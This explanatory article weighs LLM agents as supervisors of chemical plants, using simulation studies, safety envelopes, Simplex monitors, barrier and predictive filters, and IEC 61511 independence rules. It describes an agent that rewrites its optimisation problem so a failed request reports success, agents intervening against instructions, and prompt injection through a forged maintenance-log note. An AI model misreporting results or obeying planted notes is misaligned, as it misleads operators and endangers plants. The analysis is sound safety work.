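The LLM could adjust nine setpoints, run one of four approved procedures, do nothing or order a controlled shutdown. It could also switch on two control functions that engineers had designed. One corrects the mix of reactants, and the other, the override function, cuts production as the pressure nears its limit. The LLM could not move a valve directly. It made each decision in response to a new alarm or a two-hourly check, and accepted actions took effect after three minutes. Fixed rules limited the size of each change, and a simulation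 compared the next six hours with and without the change.

Alhazmi ran 13 48-hour scenarios three times each, with different measurement noise each time. In five scenarios the right decision was to do nothing. In another five, the basic control loops alone let the pressure rise until the plant tripped. The remaining three required a change of product grade that the basic loops couldn't achieve. The LLMs were Claude Sonnet-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

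| Who supervised the plant | Runs without a trip, of 39 | Needless interventions, of 15 | Correct final diagnosis | Average production, m³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, basic loops only | 24 | 0 | – | 754 |
| Full conventional control | 39 | 0 | – | 1,123 |
| Script with nine alarm rules | 39 | 4 | 8% | 961 |
| Sonnet-5, high effort | 39 | 9 | 67% | 999 |
| Sonnet-5, low effort | 38 | 7 | 69% | 987 |
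| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 12 | 38% | 1,001 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 12 | 64% | 1,058 |

The LLMs did better than the basic loops, but the nine-rule script and full conventional control also avoided every trip. The script's rules came from general alarm practice rather than from these scenarios. Full conventional control, which has both prepared functions on from the start, produced the most.

Two further tests suggest that having the right prepared functions available mattered more for avoiding trips on this plant than either the reasoning or the checking. In a wider set of simulated disturbances, switching on the override function at the first opportunity kept the plant running in every type of upset. And when Alhazmi removed all the checks on Sonnet-5 at high effort, it still completed all 39 runs.

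Reasoning did help with diagnosis, which would matter to the maintenance crew repairing the fault. Sonnet-5 at high effort ended with a correct cause in 26 runs, compared with three for the script. However, the model's first diagnosis was right in only 10 runs, and it reached a correct diagnosis and kept it in 22.

How engineers describe the plant to the model also matters. In an early version, the plant summary given to the model listed the target and actual product grades as separate numbers, and in three of nine grade-change runs the model never switched on the function that would have corrected the error. Once the summary listed the difference between the two, the model switched the function on in all nine runs, and the average error fell from 4.8 to 0.3 percentage points.

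The LLMs' clearest weakness was intervening when no action was needed, which they did in 40 of 60 such runs across the four configurations. They had been instructed to leave self-correcting disturbances alone, and they had an exact forecast of what would happen if they did. Most of these interventions did little harm, but one tripped the plant. GLM-5.2 took five actions in under six hours in response to a disturbance that the basic loops would have handled, and together these actions drained a vessel far enough to trigger its low-level trip.

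The other two trips followed wrong diagnoses. Sonnet-5 at low effort misdiagnosed the fault as a sticking valve and corrected the reactant mix too late. GLM-5.2 identified the right cause, but half an hour later it switched to a diagnosis of feed loss, which hadn't happened. In all three cases, every action that reached the plant had passed the checks. The simulation tested each action separately over six hours, but the damage came from several actions combined over a longer period.

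Alhazmi proposes a gate that blocks the agent from intervening when the plant is forecast to stay within limits anyway. This would make the agent less intrusive but also less useful. In a small pilot with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a conservative gate cut the share of time the agent managed the plant without handing over to an operator from 100 to 41 percent.

This experiment seriously weakens the case for using an agent to handle familiar upsets, because a short script or well-maintained conventional control may work just as well. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar upsets, because the prepared functions could deal with every fault in the main test, so the LLMs never had to find a remedy that engineers had not already provided.

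### Twenty faults and five kinds of check

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) gave agents a simulated plant with more equipment to operate. The plant turns isopropanol into about 4 tonnes of acetone an hour, using a reactor and a distillation column. It has eight control loops, 22 alarms, five pairs of duty and standby pumps, and 11 safety interlocks that the agent cannot change. The agent can issue up to three commands in a plan. It may adjust setpoints and feed, start a standby pump, open a vent or turn on emergency cooling.

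Each of the 20 scenarios combines up to three faults. The faults include failed pumps, a leaking drum, a misleading pressure sensor and a loss of cooling in the condenser, which turns the column's vapour back into liquid. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20. Vyas and Mercangöz then compared five ways of checking the agent's plans. These are the results from the 400 of their 500 runs in which new alarms and similar events triggered the agent's decisions.

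| Check on the plan | Stops with GPT-5 nano | Stops with Qwen3 8B | Stops with Mistral 7B | Stops with Llama 3.2 3B | Seconds per decision, GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid command only | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 | 8 |
| Second opinion from the same LLM | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 | 20 |
| 30-minute simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 | 118 |
| Rules on evidence, hazards, authority and procedure | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 28 |
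| The same rules plus a simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 99 |

Each number of stops is out of 20 scenarios. The choice of check made little difference for the three larger models. The rules helped Llama, the smallest, a great deal, perhaps because they made it cite evidence and follow a procedure. When a single pump failed, Llama started the standby pump within two and a half minutes with the rules, but did nothing without them.

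Checks made more difference in the other 100 runs, in which GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes while a fault lasted. It stopped the plant in nine scenarios when it only had to issue valid commands, in 11 with a second opinion from the same model, and in five with either the simulation or the rules. Acting more often may give an agent more chances to do damage, but the two sets of runs also differed in how the software diagnosed faults and explained rejections.

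In one of these runs, the unchecked agent made an upset worse. A drum at the top of the column was leaking, and the agent lowered the drum's level setpoint, so the controller drew out even more liquid. The plant stopped 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes when no agent intervened. When the agent checked its plans in a simulation, it reduced the feed and the demand on the drum, and the plant kept running until the leak ended.

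In each of seven scenarios, most configurations failed. Four of these scenarios involved a loss of condenser cooling, and a separate search found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within its limits. In those cases it is probably best to call for help or shut down early, because an agent that keeps trying to save production only loses time.

*OperAItor* doesn't compare its agent with a simple script like Alhazmi's nine-rule one, so it can't show how much an LLM adds. Of the 11 other scenarios that stopped without an agent, eight included a failed pump with a working standby, which a conventional program can start. The other three would be better evidence for agents, because they involved a blocked vent, a misleading sensor or both, and the right response is less obvious.

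### Objections to acting agents

Cutting the feed to an overheating reactor is clearly a safety decision, so the security agencies' warning about LLMs fully applies. The evidence is also weak, which is another reason for caution. Both large studies used simulated plants, and their checks relied on perfect copies of those plants. A real plant has worn valves, drifting sensors and disturbances that nobody has measured.

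Defenders of agents can answer that engineers also train operators in simulators, because practicing on a real condenser could damage it. That is a good reason to start with simulation, but simulation results alone don't justify giving an agent authority over a real plant. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy* also mentions a simulated distillation column on which an agent handled disturbances less well than model predictive control did.

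*OperAItor* paused the simulated plant while the agent computed its response, but a real plant would keep running. When the pump that returns liquid to the column failed, the plant stopped about seven minutes later. GPT-5 nano with the rules needed 28 seconds per decision, well within that time. Mistral with the simulation averaged 405 seconds on the researchers' own computer, which leaves almost no time for detecting the fault or for the remedy to work.

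In an earlier experiment, Vyas and Mercangöz had an LLM control two small laboratory heaters, one of them cooled by a fan. The LLM took an average of 34 seconds to respond with the real heaters and 12 seconds in simulation, partly because the temperatures changed while it was revising its plan. An ordinary PID controller also held the temperature more accurately. The LLM was GPT-3.5, which is now very old, but even a faster model's measurements would be going out of date while it worked. The usual solution is to give agents only decisions that can wait a minute or more.

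An LLM may give different answers in the same situation. GPT-4o-mini, for example, succeeded in four of ten attempts with the stuck cooling valve. Neither large study measured this well, since *OperAItor* ran each combination once and Alhazmi's repeats were designed to vary only the measurement noise. In Lichtenberg's *'Sometimes it's more expensive than having humans'* (2026), Honeywell's technology chief said that customers demand 99.9999 percent accuracy, while the leading models "could be at 85%".

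People vary between shifts too, and an agent can replay last year's upsets before starting work, which an operator can't do. The tutorial by Vyas and colleagues recommends fixing the model's version, recording it with every decision, and rerunning a library of past faults whenever the model changes. The plant would accept a new version only if its actions still passed the checks, even if it worded them differently. These tests would detect a model that had become worse at known faults, but they can't measure how it will handle a new fault.

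An agent that reads text faces a risk that conventional controllers don't. If someone adds a line to the reactor's maintenance log saying that the cooling valve is under test and the feed must stay at 9 t/h, an agent that treats the note as an instruction may leave the feed unchanged while the temperature rises. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and the tutorial describes it as a credible threat once an LLM reads plant documents.

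The rules in *OperAItor* are a partial defence. They accept only trusted evidence, such as current measurements and alarms, and the LLM's own statements don't count, so a forged note couldn't justify opening a vent if the pressure reading was normal. But the rules check only the actions an agent proposes. If the note leads the agent to do nothing, there is no plan to reject, and the reactor still depends on its alarm, operator and trip.

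## Whether the safe region can be specified and enforced

Supporters of write-back and supporters of AI agents both rely on a safety envelope, which engineers must specify before a control system can enforce it. Specifying it is fairly easy for one temperature, harder when limits depend on one another, and harder still when nobody knows all the hazards.

### One limit inside another

A plant usually has several limits on the same measurement. HSE distinguishes the safe operating limits, beyond which a hazard begins, from the narrower normal operating limits. Engineers base alarm settings on the normal limits and trip settings on the safe ones. HSE also calls for an adequate margin between each setting and its limit.

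For the invented reactor, the limits might look like this. The figures for the vessel and for normal operation are new.

| Limit | Temperature | Reason for the gap below it |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment limit of the vessel | 190 °C | The tank goes on heating for a while after a trip |
| Trip | 170 °C | The operator needs time to respond to the alarm |
| Alarm | 160 °C | The thermometer may be wrong, and needless alarms distract operators |
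| Top of normal operation | 158 °C | The temperature can overshoot its setpoint |
| Highest setpoint for the AI | 154 °C | |

Engineers can calculate the AI's limit by starting at the alarm and working down. They subtract 4 °C for overshoot, the amount by which the temperature can pass its setpoint before settling. They take off another 1 °C for measurement error and 1 °C as a margin for anything they have overlooked:

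160 − 4 − 1 − 1 = 154 °C

The authority table stops at 153 °C because its heat condition is slightly stricter. At the normal feed of 9 t/h, a limit of 480 kW allows no temperature above 153.3 °C.

The best source for the 4 °C figure is the plant's own records. Mahoney, Koltsova and Brooks (2016), in *The Role of Process History in Reducing False Alarms*, recommend using at least a year of data to cover every season. They also warn that rates of change in normal running are lower than those in a real disturbance. Overshoot is probably lower in normal running too, so a figure taken from quiet months is a minimum.

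The alarm setting may be wrong. Mahoney and colleagues examined one unit in which at least one variable was in alarm at every moment of a year. Some of those alarms were for a heat-recovery method that the plant had used only briefly, during its initial startup. A limit on the AI calculated from such an alarm would be meaningless.

Some plants have never separated the two kinds of limit. According to Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common*, some sites document only one set, or point to the settings of their alarms and relief valves. The consultancy exida reports in *Don't Let Your Safe Operating Limits Leave You S.O.L* that it asked companies what information mattered most in setting safe limits, and 51 percent chose either the trip and relief settings or the normal operating limits, rather than an answer such as the design constraints. That is backwards,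 because the trip setting should follow from what the equipment can withstand. Engineers at such a plant would have to work out the real limits before they could calculate limits for an AI.

### Limits that depend on each other

The AI's highest setpoint is 154 °C and the reactor's maximum feed is 10 t/h. Each is acceptable alone, but together they need 10 × (154 − 100) = 540 kW of cooling. The cooling system can remove only 510 kW, so the highest temperature it can hold depends on the feed.

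| Feed | Highest temperature the cooling can hold | Highest setpoint under both limits |
|---|---|---|
| 8 t/h | 163.8 °C | 154 °C |
| 9 t/h | 156.7 °C | 154 °C |
| 9.5 t/h | 153.7 °C | 153.7 °C |
| 10 t/h | 151 °C | 151 °C |

The plant could keep a single setpoint limit of 151 °C for every feed. That would be safe while the cooling worked properly, but the limit would be 3 °C lower than necessary at the normal feed, where the reactor spends most of its time. A formula linking the setpoint and feed would restrict the setpoint much less.

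Mahoney and colleagues found a real case in which no fixed alarm temperature worked. Two coolers each had a fan and a high-temperature alarm meant to detect when the fan stopped. Engineers had set one alarm just above the highest normal temperature, so it missed a stopped fan in cool weather. They had set the other low enough to catch every stopped fan, but it kept sounding while the fan was running. The remedy was to compare the outlet temperature with that of the process or the outside air.

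Combined limits also change with the condition of the equipment. With the fouled jacket, which can remove only 420 kW, the highest temperature the reactor can hold at 9 t/h falls from 156.7 to 146.7 °C. A formula with a fixed cooling capacity of 510 kW would still permit 154 °C.

Even a correct set of combined limits applies only to the plant's current state. Suppose the reactor is at 155 °C with a feed of 10 t/h. There is no alarm, but the reaction produces 550 kW and the temperature rises even with the cooling valve fully open. With 2 tonnes of liquid in the tank, the temperature reaches the alarm limit in about 11 minutes. Control theorists therefore look for an invariant set, a set of states that the plant never leaves once inside. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) explains that a state can satisfy every constraint and still lead to a violation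 that no command can prevent.

Whether a violation is avoidable depends on which actions the operator or AI is allowed to take. An AI that may write only the temperature setpoint has a smaller safe region than an operator, who can also cut the feed. Engineers have three main ways to keep the plant inside the safe region.

### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture pairs a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers trust. A monitor tracks the plant's state and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the plant safe.

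Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, developed the idea for plants whose managers were afraid to change working software. In one anecdote, a research department found better setpoints for a process, but the line manager refused to install them because the last change to the PLC code had stopped production. To show that Simplex could tolerate bad code, Sha and his colleagues built a machine that balanced an upright pendulum and invited the audience to put bugs in its program, which could not make the balancing worse.

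Aircraft use the same principle. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a simpler secondary one. The secondary controller is based on the Boeing 747's, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

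At the reactor, the trusted controller could be a conventional program that sets the temperature to 150 °C and cuts the feed to 8 t/h. At 158 °C, the lower feed produces 464 kW, so the cooling can bring the temperature down. Suppose engineers have verified that the program can recover the reactor from any temperature up to 158 °C. The monitor must switch to it below that limit, because the temperature can rise between checks. A common method, according to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), is to base the margin on the fastest possible change and the time between checks. Near 158 °C, with maximum feed and full cooling, the reactor warms by about 0.5 °C a minute. A monitor that checks every minute must therefore switch at 157.5 °C, and one that checks every five minutes must switch at 155.5 °C.

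Unlike a watchdog, the Simplex monitor also protects against an AI that sends bad setpoints on time, and it does not have to diagnose why they are bad.

The method assumes that the trusted controller can handle every state in which it might take over, and that it is always running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a fault in the operating system can crash the trusted controller or the monitor, removing the protection. Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple software. A system that runs the AI, its monitor and its backup on the same server would not meet that requirement.

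*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) notes that the AI's freedom is also limited by how closely engineers can establish the region in which the backup is safe. If they have verified the backup only up to 155 °C, the monitor must switch to the backup below 155 °C, even if the AI would have done well at 157 °C.

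### Slowing the approach to a limit

One bad command may not require removing the AI. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes switching from shielding, which rejects or changes a single action and leaves the AI connected.

One way to decide which actions to change is a control barrier function. This is a number that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, combined with a rule on how fast it may fall. For the reactor's alarm limit, the number could be the distance to the alarm:

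h = 160 − T

The rule might be that each step must keep at least 80 percent of the remaining distance:

next h ≥ 0.8 × h

At 155 °C, h is 5, so the next h must be at least 4 and the temperature may rise to at most 156 °C. If it rises by the full amount each time, the limits for the next three steps are 156.8, 157.4 and 158.0 °C. The permitted rise shrinks at each step, so the temperature can approach 160 °C but never pass it. At 150 °C, farther from the limit, the same rule allows a rise of 2 °C. When the AI requests a command that would exceed the permitted rise, the filter substitutes the closest permitted command.

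The rule works only if some permitted command always exists. At 155 °C and a feed of 10 t/h, the reactor warms to about 156.7 °C in five minutes even with full cooling. No setpoint can keep it at or below 156 °C, so the filter has no permitted command to choose. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this as the main difficulty with the method. Finding a valid barrier function is hard when valves and motors have limited power, although using one is easy.

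A better choice for the reactor would be its spare cooling:

h = 510 − feed × (T − 100)

At 10 t/h, h reaches zero at 151 °C, where full cooling can just hold the temperature steady. As long as the feed and the cooling capacity stay the same, a permitted command always exists. But if an operator raises the feed from 9 to 10 t/h at 153 °C, h drops from 33 to −20 at once, and the rule acts too late. An engineer can find this function by hand for a reactor with two variables, but finding it for a distillation column with dozens of interacting stages may be a research project.

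### Looking for a safe continuation

A predictive safety filter does not need a full description of the safe set in advance. When the AI proposes a command, the filter uses a model of the plant to search for a series of later commands that would keep the plant within its limits and leave it in a state known to be safe. If it finds one, it allows the command. Otherwise, it changes the command as little as it can to make such a series possible. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) adds a fallback in which the filter can always follow the rest of the last good plan.

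Suppose the reactor is at 152 °C with a feed of 9 t/h, and the operators have scheduled an increase to 10 t/h in ten minutes. The AI requests 153 °C, but the reactor must be at 151 °C or below by the time the feed rises. If it warms to 153 °C over the next five minutes, only five minutes remain for cooling, which takes nearly seven even with the valve fully open. The filter therefore reduces the request to about 152.5 °C. The simple barrier rule based on the alarm would have allowed 153 °C, because it checks only one step ahead and doesn't account for the feed.

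All of this depends on the model, and Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that minor deviations from its assumptions can make the filter fail. A small error might leave the plant just outside the region where the filter's search can find a solution. They propose a second calculation that always has a solution and steers the plant back towards that region. Schoellig and colleagues describe a more conservative remedy, in which engineers tighten the limits in the model to allow for the errors they expect.

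The three methods can be combined, and the choice depends partly on what a plant already has. A site with MPC already has a tested model, so adding a predictive filter is a fairly small step. For most other sites, a conventional program with a Simplex monitor is more realistic. Jäger and colleagues mention that filters can chatter, making rapid back-and-forth corrections near a limit. Operators would notice this, and in a plant with valves that wear, it is a reason to keep the AI's normal range well away from the limit.

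### A gate on a distillation column

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) measured how a check of this kind affects an LLM-based agent. The agent was tested on a simulated 40-stage distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. The specification was 99 percent purity at the top, with 1 percent of the same substance left at the bottom. Adjusting the purity at one end strongly affects the purity at the other.

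Rosenthal compared four arrangements:

- PID controllers alone, with fixed purity targets;
- linear MPC in place of the PID purity controllers;
- an agent using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which gave the MPC new purity targets every five minutes;
- the same agent and MPC, with a gate between them.

For each proposal, the gate copied the simulated column and ran the copy 30 minutes ahead with the proposed targets. It then checked nine constraints covering the purities, the liquid held at the top and bottom, physically possible flows and compositions, and actuator ranges. If the copy broke any constraint, the gate blocked the proposal, kept the last accepted targets and recorded the margin on all nine. Unlike a predictive filter, it did not search for a safe continuation. If it blocked the first proposal, the run ended because there were no earlier targets to keep.

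Rosenthal tested the ungated agent and MPC at 16 operating points and added up the purity error over each run. When the column started away from its specification and had to reach it, the agent's 95th-percentile error was 2.8 times smaller than MPC's. But the agent's error was about ten times larger than MPC's when the column was already on specification and had to stay there during a disturbance.

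The agent's advantage over MPC in reaching the specification warrants some caution. About 416 of its 800 attempts collapsed, so the comparison seems to rest on the attempts that didn't. The MPC was also linear with one fixed tuning, and one that adapted to each operating point might have closed the gap. The finding that the agent handles disturbances worse than MPC is firmer, because a second model, Nemotron-3-Super, was also worse, though by a factor of about two.

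The test applied the same disturbances to all four arrangements at the column's normal operating point. A lower error is better, and the agent's figures are medians of ten runs.

| Disturbance | PID alone | MPC | Agent | Agent with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed flow up 20% | 0.331 | 0.013 | 0.133 | About the same as the agent; no blocks |
| Feed flow down 20% | 0.304 | 0.021 | 0.198 | 0.061 |
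| Feed richer by 10% | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Feed poorer by 10% | 0.018 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.007 |

The gate improved on the agent in two rows, mostly by blocking its proposals. In the last three rows, the gate blocked 11 of the 12 proposals in every run and held the column at its specification, so the agent had almost no influence. Rosenthal also tried the ungated agent on top of the PID controllers, without MPC, and it did worse than the PID controllers alone under every disturbance.

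The agent's worst failure occurred at one operating point, where a rise in feed flow pushed the bottom purity off its target. In six of ten runs, the agent treated the disturbed value as the new target and kept moving the target as the column drifted. The gate reduced the median error there from 6.40 to 0.49, but it did not bring the column back, because each early step of the drift had passed all nine constraints and the last accepted target was already wrong. Adding one line to the agent's instructions prevented the behaviour in all ten runs.

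In 200 runs with the gate, it blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals. Of these blocks, 534 occurred because the top product's purity specification and its upper safety limit were both 99 percent. After most disturbances, the MPC settled at a purity 0.004 to 0.063 percentage points above the target, which was good control but which the gate treated as a violation.

Of the 590 blocks, 318 were useful because they replaced a target that departed from the specification with the specification itself. Another 221 blocked the specification and then replaced it with itself, so they changed nothing. The other 51 ended the run. Fifty of those came from one operating point, where the first proposal in every run was the specification and the gate rejected it. The gate therefore kept the agent from running at all at the point where it behaved best without the gate.

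Rosenthal recommends placing the target inside the limit by at least the controller's usual error after settling, but has not yet tested this. A target of 98.9 percent would leave enough room for the largest deviation. If customers need the full 99 percent, engineers should ask why the upper limit exists, since a slightly purer product is seldom dangerous. The reactor's 154 °C limit avoids the problem because its calculation already subtracts overshoot and error. A plant that copied its product specifications into a list of safety limits would probably get the same result as Rosenthal.

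### Safe ends, unsafe paths and altered problems

Every proposal in these experiments was a target, checked against constraints that the agent couldn't change. Agents that plan several steps or set up their own calculations can fail in other ways. *A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists eight such failures for AI agents that run power grids, and two apply directly to a chemical plant.

A plan can start and end in safe states but pass through an unsafe one. Suppose an AI agent is moving a reactor from 153 °C with a feed of 9 t/h, which needs 477 kW of cooling, to 148 °C with a feed of 10 t/h, which needs 480 kW. The cooling system can handle both states. If the agent lowers the temperature first, the reactor passes through 148 °C at 9 t/h, which needs only 432 kW. If it raises the feed first, the reactor needs 530 kW, which is more than the cooling system can remove, so it heats up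 whatever the temperature setpoint. Both orders would pass a check that compares only the start and end states with a table of limits.

The other failure occurs when the problem has no solution. Suppose a manager asks for 10 t/h at 153 °C with 30 kW of cooling in reserve, and the reactor can't do it. A conventional optimiser would report that, or would break a constraint that engineers had marked in advance as breakable. An agent that writes its own optimisation problem can instead drop the reserve, raise the assumed cooling to 530 kW and report success. Zhang and colleagues explain that this is hard to catch because the check compares the answer with the altered problem, so the answer passes.

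The proposed remedy is to authorise the agent's formulation of the problem as well as its action. The plant specifies in advance which constraints the agent may relax, and a separate layer can veto the formulation. At the reactor, the agent might be allowed to give up some production or product quality, but never to relax the heat condition. The control system would keep its own copy of that condition and ignore the agent's version.

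Zhang and colleagues add these checks gradually, in five levels. The labels resemble those of the ExxonMobil scheme but have different meanings.

| Level | What the authorisation adds | Evidence for promotion |
|---|---|---|
| A1, read-only | Which data the agent may retrieve | Every item has a source label, and staff can replay the agent's work |
| A2, advisory | Which kinds of problem it may pose | Staff can explain why they accepted or rejected its advice |
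| A3, bounded orchestration | Which constraints it may propose to relax, without acting | In rare conditions, its choices reflect what matters physically |
| A4, bounded loop | Limits on the whole path, and a quota on commitments to others | The whole path stays within limits, and no commitments conflict |
| A5, supervised | All of the above together | Records of drills in which people take over in rare conditions |

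The check on the path starts at A4, when the agent begins to act by itself. Promotion depends on evidence from rare conditions, so a year of uneventful operation does little to justify it. The plant must also repeat the assessment whenever the agent's memory or tools change. So far, the eight failures are predictions rather than a record of accidents, since the few existing prototypes have run on simulators. They still describe a real gap, because an authority table with one row per variable does not specify the order of two writes.

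### Hazards that nobody wrote down

All three methods of enforcement guard only against the hazards engineers have listed, and the list is never complete. Some limits, such as production targets and equipment ratings, are well known, but others, as Mahoney and colleagues put it, are "hidden deep in the thermodynamics, chemistry, and fluid dynamics of the process". They add that design data and hazard studies are essential for choosing alarm limits but not sufficient, because equipment wears, catalysts age and raw materials change. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues call the general problem a specification bottleneck. Safety requirements are scattered across regulations, procedures, incident reports and the unwritten knowledge of staff, and a formula can be valid in form but leave out an important exception.

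The next objection is that sensors can be faulty. Mahoney and colleagues think a process unit of any reasonable size probably has some instrument or operating problem at any given time. If a feed meter read too low, the heat condition, the barrier function and the predictive filter would all indicate spare cooling that doesn't exist.

The model can be wrong even when the sensors are right. Suppose deposits have reduced the cooling capacity to 470 kW and nobody has noticed. A setpoint of 153 °C at 9 t/h needs 477 kW, which is within the table's limit of 480 kW, so the control system accepts it even though the cooling is no longer sufficient. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues describe this kind of failure in general terms as correct reasoning from a model that is wrong about the world. The problem did not arise with Rosenthal's gate, because its copy of the column was exact.

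Supporters of write-back reasonably reply to the first objection that they need only find a smaller region well inside the safe one, not the safe region's true edge. Mahoney and colleagues observe that a plant's records of normal operation reflect its hidden constraints, since operators have kept the process within them. Engineers could therefore confine the AI to combinations of temperature and feed that the reactor has held for long periods without trouble. This rules out any improvement outside past experience, and it protects less well when the plant itself has changed, as with the fouled jacket.

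A hazard study can then concentrate on what the AI is able to write. In the usual method, a team goes through the plant and asks what would happen if each quantity were too high, too low, too early or too late. For the temperature setpoint, the questions might be:

- What happens if the AI holds it at 153 °C for a month, or at 145 °C?
- What if it moves by the largest permitted step at every opportunity?
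- What if the feed, the cooling water or the raw material changes just after a write?
- Which faulty sensor would make a dangerous setpoint look safe?

A team might finish studying one setpoint in a day. The findings lead to practical changes, such as a weekly test of the cooling capacity. With 50 writable setpoints, the team can't study every combination, which is a strong argument for letting an AI write only a few.

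Conservative limits also give some protection against sensor and model errors. The 30 kW reserve covers a drop in cooling from 510 to 480 kW, but not to 470 kW. For larger drops, the reactor depends on the alarm and on a trip with its own thermometer, which acts at 170 °C regardless of the feed meter reading or the model's prediction. The trip makes an imperfect envelope tolerable, as long as the trip stays independent of the AI.

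This reply is persuasive for an AI that adjusts one or two setpoints in steady running, but much less so for an agent that handles upsets. During an upset, the plant is already outside the conditions in its records, the model is at its least reliable, and a faulty sensor may be the cause. Limits based on those records would disconnect the agent just when its supporters want it to act, and wider limits would rest mainly on simulations.

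## Whether the safety layers stay independent of the AI

The more gaps the safety envelope has, the more the plant depends on the trip at 170 °C. Supporters of write-back accept this, arguing that nobody has to prove an AI safe if a separate system will shut the reactor down whatever the AI has written. In their view, engineers can thoroughly test and certify the simple trip and leave the AI uncertified.

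The ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), covers using conventional safety functions to protect equipment that an AI controls. This protection can fail if the AI, or an attacker who has taken it over, is able to disable the safety trip. It can also fail if the AI needs the trip so often that the trip's occasional failures become a significant risk.

### What IEC 61511 requires

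IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems (SIS) in process plants, requires enough separation between the SIS and the ordinary control system that the control system cannot compromise the SIS. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009) reproduces the standard's first edition, from 2003, which a second edition replaced in 2016.

The control system and the safety system may exchange operating information, so an AI may read the trip's thermometer. They may also share a sensor or a valve. But if a failure of the shared device would both upset the process and disable the trip, engineers must show that the overall risk is acceptable before the systems share it.

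Several of the detailed rules become more important once an AI can write:

- Engineers must record what could place a demand on each safety function, meaning a situation in which it has to act, and how often they expect this. Giving an AI write access changes both entries.
- After a trip, the SIS normally has to hold the process in its safe state until a reset. An AI that could send the reset could restart the reactor before anyone had found the cause.
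- Bypass switches, which disable a safety function during tests and repairs, need key locks or passwords.
- Smart sensors need protection against remote changes to their settings, unless a safety review permits such changes.
- The operators' screens must not be able to change the SIS program. Where the control system has to send safety information to the SIS, it may write only to selected variables.

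The standard also limits how much a plant may rely on its ordinary control system, through which the AI acts. Engineers may not assume a failure rate lower than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, the same figure HSE uses. If they count part of the control system as a protective layer, they may claim that it reduces the risk by a factor of about ten at most. Ed Marszal, who heads the consultancy Kenexis and has worked on the American committee for the standard since 1994, confirms in the company's podcast that the 2016 edition has both limits.

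Marszal considers the failure rate pessimistic because it implies that a small plant with 100 control loops has about ten dangerous failures a year. He still accepts it, partly because companies often change control loops without the formal review that safety systems get, which leaves more room for human error. A company that wants to claim a lower rate has to design and maintain the loop as a safety-critical controller under the standard.

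By the same reasoning, a plant can't claim that its AI will push the reactor to the point where it trips less often than once every 11 years, unless the company develops the AI as safety equipment. The separate trip was supposed to make that unnecessary.

### One extra demand a year

At the permitted failure rate, ordinary control places about 0.09 demands a year on the trip:

0.00001 per hour × 8,760 hours = 0.0876 per year

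The table compares this with an AI that adds one demand a year. An unprotected event is a demand on which the trip fails.

| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Demands per year | 0.09 | 1.09 |
| Chance that the trip fails on a demand | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Unprotected events per year | 0.0009 | 0.011 |
| Average time between them | About 1,100 years | About 90 years |

Unprotected events become about twelve times as frequent, even though the safety trip is as reliable as before and the AI can't interfere with it. The AI's error rate therefore still matters when the safety layer is independent.

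A much more reliable trip could compensate. IEC 61511 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). A SIL 1 function reduces risk by a factor of 10 to 100, a SIL 2 function by 100 to 1,000, and a SIL 3 function by 1,000 to 10,000. The reactor's trip is at the top of the SIL 1 range. To bring unprotected events back to 0.0009 a year, it would have to fail no more than once in about 1,240 demands, which is SIL 3. Under the standard's 2003 edition, a SIL 1 function could normally rely on one sensor and one valve, while a SIL 3 function needed enough of each to keep working after two failures.

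The extra demand also changes how engineers assess the trip. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) defines low-demand operation as no more than one demand a year, and the trip now faces just over that, at 1.09. For continuous operation, engineers rate a safety function by its dangerous failures per hour instead of its failures per demand. Simple multiplication also begins to overstate the number of accidents at this demand rate, because an undetected fault in the trip can cause only one accident before someone discovers it. The factor of twelve is therefore approximate.

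It also depends on the pessimistic figure for ordinary control. If the reactor's control system really caused a demand only once in 50 years, adding the AI would multiply demands by 51. The number of unprotected events with the AI would hardly change, since the AI causes nearly all of them in either case.

Under the standard, the plant must assume at least one dangerous control failure in 11 years, even though a good AI might keep the reactor steadier and so reduce the demands. An AI that caused a single demand in that time would double the total. No plant can measure so low a rate within a few months, so the sensible rule is to suspend the AI's write access after any trip it may have caused, until engineers have found the reason.

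### How much the control system's own limits count

The heat condition in the authority table, and then the operator's response to the 160 °C alarm, can each stop a bad setpoint before it leads to a trip. The heat condition and the alarm normally run in the same control system. As Marszal explains in another Kenexis episode, the 2016 edition limits how many protective layers a plant may claim in that system. The plant may claim one if a control system failure starts the chain of events, and two if something else does, such as a failed pump.

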